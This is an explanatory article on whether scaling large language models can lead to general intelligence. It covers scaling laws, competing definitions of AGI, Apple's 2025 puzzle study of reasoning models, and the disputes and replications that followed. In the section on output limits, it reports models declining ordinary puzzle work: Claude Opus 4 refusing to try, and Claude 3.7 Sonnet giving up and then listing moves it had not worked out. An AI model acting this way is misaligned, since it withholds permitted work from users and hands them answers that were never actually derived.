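# Can large language models scale to general intelligence? The evidence, including the failure of reasoning models on complex tasks

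## What the question means: general intelligence, scaling and reasoning models

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI system that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and is then trained further to make it useful. LLMs are the core of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and larger networks with much the same method. Researchers disagree on whether more scaling will turn LLMs into AGI. Skeptics point to studies of reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out long reasoning before they answer. In these studies, the models solve small versions of a puzzle but fail abruptly as the puzzle grows. Optimists point to fast-rising test scores and to models that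 now finish tasks that take a skilled person hours. Some of the disagreement arises because people on both sides use "AGI", "scaling" and even "model" in different senses.

### From one task to many

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. Engineers choose a network with many adjustable values, called parameters, and a training program gradually changes those values so that the network makes fewer errors on the examples. For decades, the resulting systems were usually narrow, meaning that each did one task. A spam filter sorted mail and a chess engine chose moves, but neither could do the other's job. Skill and generality are separate quantities. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* illustrates this with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs, which were barely articulate but general.

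LLMs also train on a single task, predicting the next token, which is about three quarters of an English word. The network reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The breadth of ability comes from the variety of the text. Continuing "The capital of Australia is" requires a fact, continuing "17 × 6 =" requires arithmetic, and continuing half of a computer program requires some grasp of the program's purpose. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider capacity.

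Human brains seem to work differently, since people who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Joscha Bach, another researcher in the same article, objects that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet. Agüera y Arcas's argument explains why LLMs have broad abilities, but it gives much less reason to expect them to be reliable, because a network can predict arithmetic in ordinary text quite well without learning a method that works for numbers of any length.

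### Three ways of scaling

The first LLMs improved through **pretraining**, the long run of next-token prediction just described. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted a formula, or scaling law, to the results of many such runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and endless data, because nobody can fully predict what people write. A/N^α is the extra error from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited data. The researchers estimated the constants A, B, α and β from over 400 models.

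The formula helps developers divide a fixed computing budget between a larger network and more text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so increasing one leaves less for the other. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, and that most large models of the time were trained on too little text for their size. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

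With α near 0.34, increasing the number of parameters tenfold divides the size term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2. The total loss falls much less. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refits the formula on another body of text and gets 0.353 for both exponents. With Chinchilla's size and data, that version gives a loss of about 2.02, of which 1.87 is the floor E and 0.08 comes from the network's size. Ten times the parameters would reduce the total to about 1.98, a fall of 2%.

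The formula forecasts only the loss, L, and a 2% fall in L could come with a large gain in ability or none, so abilities have to be tested directly. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in ordinary text have little to do with reasoning. A model can therefore lower its loss by getting better at predicting names and turns of phrase, without improving at algebra. It can also get much better at proofs while its average loss hardly changes, because a proof is right only if every step is right, and a slight improvement at the few tokens where proofs go wrong can turn many failures into successes.

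The formula has limits even as a forecast of L. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), it describes Hoffmann and colleagues' own data well, but its predictions worsen as the gap in compute between the runs used for fitting and the run being predicted grows. This gives some support to a complaint by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, that scaling laws are empirical observations, like Moore's law, but people treat them as properties of the universe.

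**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** came into wide use later. It builds on the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. The training program gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question or a programming task with tests. The model writes many attempts, each with its own chain of thought. A checking program marks each final answer 1 or 0, and the training program then shifts the parameters to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. Nobody has to write or grade the reasoning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. The method applies most directly to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, which it cannot do for a legal opinion or a business plan.

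Studies of this training often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The score depends heavily on k. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Training can therefore raise pass@1 a lot without changing pass@100, by making the model reliably solve problems it already solved occasionally. Whether reinforcement learning does more than that is contested.

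The remaining way to scale is **test-time compute**, the computing power a model uses while it answers. A reasoning model can write a longer chain of thought, or make several attempts and return the most common answer. Developers let users control this with a reasoning-effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, describes the settings of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a trade-off between intelligence and cost. On the company's index of tests, GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting took first place with about 40% fewer output tokens than its predecessor, so better training can replace some test-time compute.

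### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system qualifies by the work it does, regardless of its mental make-up. No single test can settle whether a system qualifies, and it is unclear how much physical work "most" includes. OpenAI has moved away from the term, and its new principles of April 2026 put less weight on AGI, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports.

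*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems separately on performance and generality. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the lowest performance level is "emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" means better than everyone. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a virtuoso only in a narrow domain, whereas a general system has to reach the threshold across most cognitive tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) classes the systems of about 2024 as only "emerging AGI" on this scale. According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, the 2025 update of *Levels of AGI* still does not rate AI as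 "competent".

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires AGI to at least match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. The abilities are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from over a century of test results, and the tests for each are adapted from those for people.

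| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

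The website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish these results gives no totals for later models, so 57% is a 2025 figure and is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The total also depends on how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the first published figure for GPT-5, 58%, and replaces the plain average with a family of averages that penalise imbalance. In the strictest of these, a strong ability cannot make up for a missing one (a geometric mean is zero if any score is zero), and GPT-5's score over the whole family drops to about 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total and recommend reporting the profile of scores.

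Because psychologists fixed the list of ten abilities in advance, a system cannot pass by excelling at a favourable few. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out a different weakness, which is that the list requires breadth across domains without requiring a system to carry its skill over to novel conditions. François Chollet's rival definition, in which intelligence is the efficiency of learning new skills, makes that ability central.

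The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Suppose a system gets full marks in nine of the ten abilities but zero in long-term memory storage, so it forgets each conversation when the next one starts. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare this condition to amnesia, it scores 90% and is not AGI. If its developers add software that saves notes and feeds them back, and the system then does most paid work better than people do, it meets OpenAI's definition. It might also rank as "expert" on the scale of Morris and colleagues, if there are few enough tasks it can't do, such as learning a trade over several months.

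Public claims about AGI use the term just as loosely. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts the briefing, in which he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". R&D World reports that Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia has said that AGI already exists, but by AGI he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. A claim that AGI has or has not arrived means little unless its author says which definition they are using.

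### Models with tools and memory

The note-saving software in that example is now common. Current models usually come with a harness, the program around the network that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Hendrycks and colleagues regard some of this as "capability contortions", which use a strength to compensate for a weakness, such as using a very long input in place of lasting memory or a search engine in place of accurate recall. They expect these workarounds to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

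In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up to Google DeepMind's levels framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing the whole AI system, including its built-in tools, rather than the network alone. They propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties. They argue that outsiders often cannot separate the network from the rest of the system, and that testing only the network would not show how the product performs. They concede that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by using a calculator. The effect can be large. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral harness and 99.9% with a specialised one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

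Testing the whole system is plainly right for an employer who wants the work done, but it tells us less about whether LLMs can scale to general intelligence. A system that passes by writing and running a program has shown that it can write the program, but the network may still be unable to carry out the steps itself.

### Three questions in one

Suppose a model multiplies three-digit numbers correctly but gets twenty-digit numbers wrong. The failure might have any of three causes, and each bears on a different question about LLMs.

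**Can this kind of network carry out general reasoning at all?** An LLM does a limited amount of computation before each token, and it can do more only by writing down intermediate results. If long multiplication needed more steps than the network could carry out, even with a chain of thought, no amount of training would help. Mathematical results about these networks are relevant to this question.

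**Does current training teach it to?** Some parameter settings might let a model multiply numbers of any length, but training might still miss them because a shortcut that works for short numbers earns nearly the same reward. The evidence on this question comes from experiments in which researchers control the training data, and from tests that make a problem larger or less familiar while keeping its rules the same.

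**Is it practical to close the gaps with more scale?** If a model knows the method but slips once in every few hundred steps, further training, repeated attempts or a calculator would fix the failure, and the dispute is about how many resources that would take. Some gaps may not close this way. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect ordinary research and engineering to fix most of the weaknesses in GPT-5's profile, but they think lasting memory needs a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models. (Khoja is a co-author of the scoring framework.) Where scale does work, pretraining gives an idea of the compute needed. In the 2023 refit of the scaling law, using ten times the parameters and ten times the data takes a hundred times the compute and removes 56% of the error above the floor.

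## Apple's 2025 puzzle study and the dispute over its results

In June 2025, a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which became the best-known evidence that reasoning models fail abruptly as a problem grows. When the team gave several models larger and larger versions of the same four puzzles, accuracy on every puzzle fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. The team concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics replied within days that the tests were faulty, and the team later answered the main objections in a revised version.

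### The puzzles and the set-up

Most tests of reasoning models use competition mathematics. Researchers cannot adjust the difficulty of these problems and often cannot tell whether a model saw them in training. Shojaee and colleagues found that models with and without reasoning did about equally well on MATH-500, an older set of problems, when both could use the same number of tokens. On the AIME, an American school competition, the reasoning models did better, and their lead was larger on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one. The 2025 problems may have been harder and rewarded reasoning, but human contestants scored higher that year, so it is also possible that the models had already seen the 2024 problems. A puzzle with an adjustable number of pieces avoids much of this trouble, because its rules stay the same as it grows and a program can check every move.

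The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with n disks stacked on the first from the largest at the bottom to the smallest at the top. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the shortest solution, the player moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the smaller disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

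Checker Jumping uses a row of 2n + 1 squares, with n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and an empty square between them. The two colours have to change places. Checkers move only forward, either by sliding into the empty square or by jumping over one checker of the other colour to reach it. The exchange takes n² jumps, because every red checker has to pass every blue one, and 2n slides. The total is (n + 1)² − 1, so four checkers of each colour need 24 moves.

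In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents have to cross a river in a boat that cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more. Three pairs need 11 crossings.

Blocks World starts with n blocks in two stacks. The player has to combine them into one stack that alternates between blocks from the two original stacks. The player can move only the top block of a stack each time and can use a third space as a workspace. The number of moves needed grows roughly in proportion to n.

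The team compared pairs of models that differed mainly in whether they reasoned at length. One pair was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and the other was DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3. The team also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini, whose chain of thought is hidden, and of a smaller model trained on R1's output. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of each puzzle without tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator played through the moves. An attempt counted as correct only if every move was legal and the pieces ended up in the right place, but the solution did not have to be the shortest.

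The scoring is strict, since one bad move in 255 counts the same as 255 bad moves. The sample of 25 attempts is also fairly small. A model that solves a puzzle 11% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing all 25, so a score of zero means success was rare but perhaps not impossible.

### What the models did

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, while using fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds failed. This was still true when the team gave the ordinary models extra attempts so that both kinds used the same number of tokens.

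On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost always right with 5 disks. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, reads its accuracy from the charts as just under 80% with 7 disks and close to zero with 8. R1's accuracy was 18.2% with 8 disks and zero with 9. A model could make a hundred correct moves on the Tower of Hanoi but fail much earlier on River Crossing, where most models could not get three pairs across. Claude typically broke a rule by about the fourth of the 11 crossings. On Checker Jumping, accuracy collapsed at around 24 moves.

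The number of thinking tokens rose as the puzzles grew, peaked near the size at which accuracy collapsed, and then unexpectedly fell, although the models mostly had plenty of their token budget left. The fall was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues call this a scaling limit in the models' reasoning, but there are several competing explanations.

Because Claude's chain of thought is visible, the team could extract and check every candidate solution in it. On easy puzzles Claude often found the right answer early and then carried on. With two disks, where the solution takes three moves, it repeatedly wrote out the same correct answer, interrupting itself to discuss a supposed typing error in the question. On medium puzzles it tried wrong solutions first and reached the right one late, and on large puzzles it never reached one. In the River Crossing transcripts,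 Claude had a more basic problem applying the puzzle's rule. In one attempt with two pairs, it rejected three legal positions as breaking the rule, then overlooked a crossing that left an actor with a rival agent, and declared its solution correct.

The most surprising result was that accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at about the same number of disks even when the team included the recursive solution in the question, so that the model only had to carry out the steps. Mirzadeh told Marcus that this experiment, more than the failure to solve the puzzle, is why the team regards the models' process as illogical.

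Some critics replied that the models already knew the procedure for a puzzle as famous as the Tower of Hanoi, so supplying it added nothing. The team therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again found no meaningful gain. But the second experiment is weaker because it does not test whether a model can follow a direct procedure, as the Tower of Hanoi version does. The pseudocode for Checker Jumping tells the model to try every possible move at each position and to back up whenever it gets stuck. Writing out that search can take many more steps than the solution itself, and the model still has to find the solution.

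Shojaee and colleagues also recorded where each failed solution first went wrong. With 8 disks, the first error usually came after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. With 10 disks it came at around move 100 of 1,023, while with 12 disks it sometimes came before move 50. A program that runs the recursive procedure would not make more mistakes in its first 50 moves just because the stack had two extra disks at the bottom, so something in the models' approach changed with the size of the puzzle.

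### The limit on output

A full answer for many disks is very long, and a model that runs out of tokens will fail however well it understands the puzzle. Lawsen (2025) made this objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that spread widely online. Alex Lawsen, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had Claude Opus write most of the text. He later explained that he had intended it as "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as an "error-ridden joke". Still, anyone can check its arguments, and some are right.

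The argument about length was wrong at first. The original version, as 9to5Mac (2025) reported, accused the Apple team of ignoring the token budget in their account of the collapse at 8 disks and above. Lawsen had assumed that a model writes out all the moves so far at every step, which makes the text grow with the square of the number of moves. At 10 tokens a move, 8 disks would then take about 326,000 tokens, or five times the budget. Readers pointed out that models facing a large puzzle write the list just once, at the end, and he corrected the calculation. With the same 10 tokens a move, the corrected figures are:

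| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Share of a 64,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

A model could write the 8-disk solution 25 times within its token limit, so the limit cannot explain the failure at 8 disks. Marcus makes the same point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. The limit does rule out a full list of moves for 13 or more disks. It might also cause failures at 12, since drafting the list in the chain of thought and then copying it into the answer would take about 82,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes above 12 from their revised paper.

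Lawsen's corrected comment claims instead that the models choose to stop. He cites a transcript from another user's replication in which a model writes that the pattern continues and that it will stop to avoid making the answer too long. Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reproduced part of the study and reports similar behavior in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). With 9 or more disks, he found, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed the wrong moves without working them out. The newer Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to try. Sean Goedecke, whose tests Dubach discusses in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, also saw models give up before starting. He argues that results for 8 and 10 disks therefore can't be compared, since the smaller puzzle tests whether a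 model can work through the algorithm and the larger one tests whether it can find a way to avoid doing so.

This is a good explanation for what happens from 9 disks upward. It would also account for the shorter chains of thought and for the early errors at 12 disks, where the model may be guessing the list of moves. It is less convincing at 8 disks. Chan saw the refusals only from 9 disks upward, and a list that was cut short would contain only legal moves, whereas the 8-disk solutions typically contained an illegal move about a fifth of the way through.

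*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), a replication from Spain, tested the explanation more directly by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. Each request started from the position the model had reached in its last reply, so no single answer had to be long. In ten runs at each size from 3 to 10 disks, the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. It also used fewer tokens per request at the sizes it could not solve, although each request asked for the same small number of moves. Two copies of the model taking turns with a shared memory did worse and started having trouble at 4 disks. In most of these runs, they kept making legal moves back and forth without solving the puzzle.

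These results make it hard to blame the failures on a reluctance to write long answers. But the step-by-step method is not a pure test of reasoning either. A run still fails if any reply contains a mistake, so small errors have as many chances to ruin it as when the model writes the whole list at once. A model that starts in the middle of a solution also has to work out how far the solution has got before it can continue, which isn't necessary when writing the whole list in order.

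Lawsen also tested models without asking for a list of moves. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program in the language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for proper statistics. He concludes that the models' reasoning was intact and only the format had held them back. This conclusion is too strong, because the program is a standard exercise for beginners and a model can recall it without solving anything. The result does show that the models knew the method. The Apple team found that supplying the method made no difference, which also suggests that the models didn't fail for lack of it. The models lacked the ability, or perhaps the disposition, to carry it out step by step for 255 moves.

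### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was correct from the start. The original study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, which are impossible to solve. At most five pairs can cross with a boat that size, and at most three with a boat that holds two. If the boat holds four or more, any number of pairs can cross.

Six pairs cannot cross in a boat for three because, once there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be on the same bank as their own agent. As long as that lasts, only complete pairs can cross, and the boat has room for just one. All six pairs start on the left bank. The first trip that puts agents on the right bank can take at most three of them, so there are then at most three complete pairs on the right. After that, one pair comes back, one pair goes over, and so on, which leaves at least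 four agents on the left whenever the boat is there. The agents on the right could all return, but that would only start the process again. Otherwise, the pattern ends only if all the agents on the left cross together and leave their actors to follow, and four agents do not fit in the boat. With five pairs, exactly three agents remain on the left, so they can cross together.

Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They explain that six pairs need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the puzzle. They add that leaving out the larger puzzles hardly matters, because most of the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved. They are right on this narrow point. Lawsen says that the models scored zero for recognising that a puzzle was unsolvable, but he gives no transcript in which a model did so, and models that fail with three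 pairs would presumably have failed with six whatever the size of the boat.

The replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues casts more doubt on the three-pair result. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, with 2 to 100 pairs and boats for two to four people. The model had little difficulty with a boat for two, the size the Apple team used for three pairs. The early failure in the Apple study was therefore probably a weakness of the models Apple tested, which a model available in the same year did not share. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had the most difficulty with four and five pairs and a boat for three, and used the most tokens on those puzzles.

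Dellibarda Varela and colleagues present the 100-pair result as a highly complex task that would challenge human solvers. The solution is long but follows a very simple pattern. Two pairs go over and one pair comes back, so each round trip moves one more pair across. After 98 round trips and a final crossing, 197 crossings in all, everyone is on the right bank. Five pairs with a boat for three need far fewer crossings, but the solution has to go through a tightly constrained step where the last three agents exactly fill the boat. If the same model can list about 200 correct crossings, it can write a long answer without errors, so the length of the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi solution can't be the whole problem.

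Chan also found that the models did much better with three pairs when he called the puzzle by one of its common names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", instead of using actors and agents. Changing the names should not affect a solver that understands the rules. Sometimes the final answer was right even though the chain of thought had never reached it, which suggests that the model had memorised the solution. Chan offers this as the best case for the Apple team's view, and it is stronger evidence of shallow reasoning than much of what they published.

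### Random choices and the measure of difficulty

A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Some critics suspected that over thousands of tokens, an unlucky choice would almost certainly spoil the answer. Shojaee and colleagues therefore reran R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. R1 still collapsed, and on two puzzles it did so earlier. In the Tower of Hanoi, it failed at 8 disks, where it had previously solved 18.2% of the puzzles. In Blocks World, it failed at 4 blocks. With random choices, it had solved 44.1% of the 4-block puzzles and had not collapsed until 30 blocks.

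That rules out unlucky token sampling, but not an accumulation of small errors. At temperature zero, a model still makes a mistake whenever its most probable token is wrong, and a longer solution gives this more chances to happen. If anything, the result suggests that some randomness helps, by giving the model a chance to leave a bad line of reasoning.

Another objection concerns what it means for a puzzle to be harder. Shojaee and colleagues compared puzzles by the number of moves in the shortest solution. Lawsen replied that this confuses difficulty with tedium. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves, but each one is easy to choose. A player can move the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and in between there is only one legal move that does not involve it. Blocks World has much shorter solutions but many more choices at each step, and finding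 the shortest solution is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the puzzle grows. Lawsen adds that the original question asked for the minimum number of moves, so the models might have worked on a harder problem than the one the simulator marked. (The revised paper prints the question without the word "minimum".)

Chan uses this distinction to explain why Claude solved 31 moves of Hanoi but failed at 11 river crossings. Hanoi requires following a known procedure, whereas River Crossing requires a search. Shojaee and colleagues reply that there are far fewer possible 11-move crossings than 255-move Hanoi solutions. But the number of possibilities matters only to a player who has to search, and one who knows the Hanoi rule doesn't. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that Claude failed because its training data had few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, which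 are rare on the web. Chan points out that solutions for three pairs are easy to find online, including on Wikipedia.

The objection is valid for comparisons between puzzles, and the Apple team largely accept it. They say they use size mainly to follow a model's behaviour within one puzzle. Within the Tower of Hanoi, the objection makes the failure look worse. If every move is easy to choose, the eighth disk requires more moves but no new idea, so a solver that used the procedure should take longer but not fail.

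### Tools and human limits

Critics question why anyone would want a language model to write out the moves by hand. Chan notes that ordinary chatbots can already run code, and that a simple program can print all 32,767 moves for 15 disks in under a second. Like Burnell and colleagues, he would judge the whole system. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to observe the reasoning, not to obtain the solution. They compare the puzzles to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it instantly. They also doubt that a model that cannot reliably follow a sequence of steps will write correct code for problems with no standard solution.

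The exam is a fair comparison for their purpose, but the prediction about code is less certain, since human programmers are far better at writing a short program than at executing it by hand for hundreds of steps. In *Seven replies*, Marcus takes the success with code as support for his long-standing view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic methods such as programs. If a language model that calls a program counts as such a combination, his disagreement with the developers is more about terminology than about what works.

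In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus concedes that many people would also fail the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, and he calls this a weakness in the study's argument. He answers that people invented computers to do long, tedious work without errors, and that an AGI should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. Chan replies that he could not write out the 1,023 moves for 10 disks without a mistake either and would write a script instead, but he does not conclude from this that he cannot reason.

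Shojaee and colleagues did not test any people, and a fair comparison would have to account for how the puzzle is presented. A child who solves it with wooden disks can see the position after every move, while the models had to list all the moves in a fixed format and keep track of the position in text. A person using pencil and paper instead of disks would probably make mistakes well before move 255, though someone who had the procedure in front of them and redrew the pegs after each move could finish.

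This part of the dispute depends on what AGI means. If AGI only has to match a well-educated adult, failing to write out 255 moves without a tool hardly disqualifies a system. Marcus wants AGI to be at least as reliable as ordinary software. The failure is serious by that standard, but no human would meet it either.

### What survives of the study

The Tower of Hanoi result has held up best. Several 2025 reasoning models had a correct procedure for solving the puzzle and plenty of room to write the answer, but they almost never produced the 255 correct moves needed for 8 disks. Breaking the task into short requests did not help another company's model. The models' nearly perfect scores with 5 disks gave little sign of this gap between having a procedure and carrying it out. Marcus sensibly concludes that success on small cases can give the illusion of mastery, so users have to test a model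 at the size they need.

The evidence for a "fundamental" barrier is much weaker. Shojaee and colleagues tested finished models, mostly through the companies' own interfaces, and had no control over the training. Their results therefore can't show that this kind of network is incapable of carrying out the procedure, or that different training would fail to teach it. Chan suggests that existing training may not have taught it because models are rewarded for solving mathematics problems and writing code, and almost never for executing an algorithm by hand for hundreds of steps. Marcus sees the failures as the latest example of a weakness he has described since 1998, that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the kind of data they were trained on. He may well be right, but the puzzle study can't establish this because nobody outside the companies knows which puzzles, or which sizes, were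 in the training data.

The Apple team acknowledges that its four puzzles test only a narrow range of reasoning. Developers have since replaced all the models used in the study, in Lawsen's and Chan's tests and in the Spanish replication, which date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact puzzle sizes at which those models failed are a poor guide to the models of 2026.

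## Later tests of adjustable difficulty, with newer models

Since the dispute over Apple's puzzles, other researchers have built tests with fewer of the same faults. Some require much shorter answers, and some have been run on models from 2026. Accuracy still falls steeply as the problems grow, but the size at which it falls varies widely between models, and even between two wordings of the same problem.

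### Measuring difficulty by lookahead

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, wanted a problem that could get harder without requiring exponentially longer answers, which the Tower of Hanoi does require. They chose route-finding in a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way links. The model reads the links as a list of number pairs, in no helpful order, and must write a path from a start node to a goal node. A simple program can solve this in time proportional to the size of the graph.

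The team measured difficulty by lookahead, which comes from earlier work on small networks trained to search graphs. Lookahead is the number of steps a solver needs before it knows which link to take first, if it explores outward from the start along all branches at once, one step at a time. The length of the path is a poor measure of difficulty because a path without branches requires no decisions.

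In the team's example, the links are 5→3, 5→4, 3→6, 4→1 and 2→3, and the task is to get from node 5 to node 6. After one step, the solver has reached nodes 3 and 4 and can't tell which is right. After two steps, it has reached node 6 through node 3, but only node 1 through node 4, so it knows to start with node 3. The lookahead is therefore 2. If the goal were a hundred steps away through node 3, but the branch through node 4 ended after three nodes, the lookahead would be 4, because the wrong branch would have run out by the fourth step. A chain with no branches has a lookahead of 1, however long it is.

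By this measure, an older test on which reasoning models had excelled was very easy. On the hard section of NLGraph, a graph benchmark from 2023, o3-mini found 99% of the paths and DeepSeek's R1 found 96%. The graphs look large, with at least 26 nodes, but any two nodes have at least a 30% chance of a link. Each node therefore has about eight neighbours or more, and almost everything is within two steps of everything else. The average path length in such a random graph is roughly

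(ln N − γ) / ln(pN) + 1/2

where N is the number of nodes, p is the probability of a link and γ is a constant, about 0.577. With N = 26 and p = 0.3, this comes to 1.8. The lookahead can't exceed the length of the path, so the average lookahead in NLGraph's hard section is below 2.

The team's replacement, the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD), has lookaheads from 2 to 800. The start node has 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches, and there are ten graphs for each combination of lookahead and branch count. Only one path leads to the goal, and each wrong branch starts out about as long as the right one, so a solver can't rule out the wrong branches early.

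### How the 2025 models failed

Rameshkumar and colleagues tested two reasoning models, R1 and o3-mini, alongside two ordinary models, DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They don't mention any use of tools. Every model's accuracy dropped abruptly and reached zero at large lookaheads. The reasoning models succeeded at larger lookaheads than the ordinary ones, up to roughly 100 to 200, but the limit was lower when there were many branches. The team could afford to run the full version of o3 only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it solved one graph in ten with two branches and none with more.

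Ten graphs per setting is an even smaller sample than Apple's 25 attempts, but bad luck can't explain zeros at one large size after another. The output limit, one of the main objections to the Apple study, can't explain them either, because R1 and o3-mini rarely reached it.

The models may have failed because they had to search further or because they had more to read. The test can't fully separate these causes, because the list of links grows with the lookahead. A graph with a lookahead of 100 has at least 200 nodes with two branches and at least 1,600 with sixteen.

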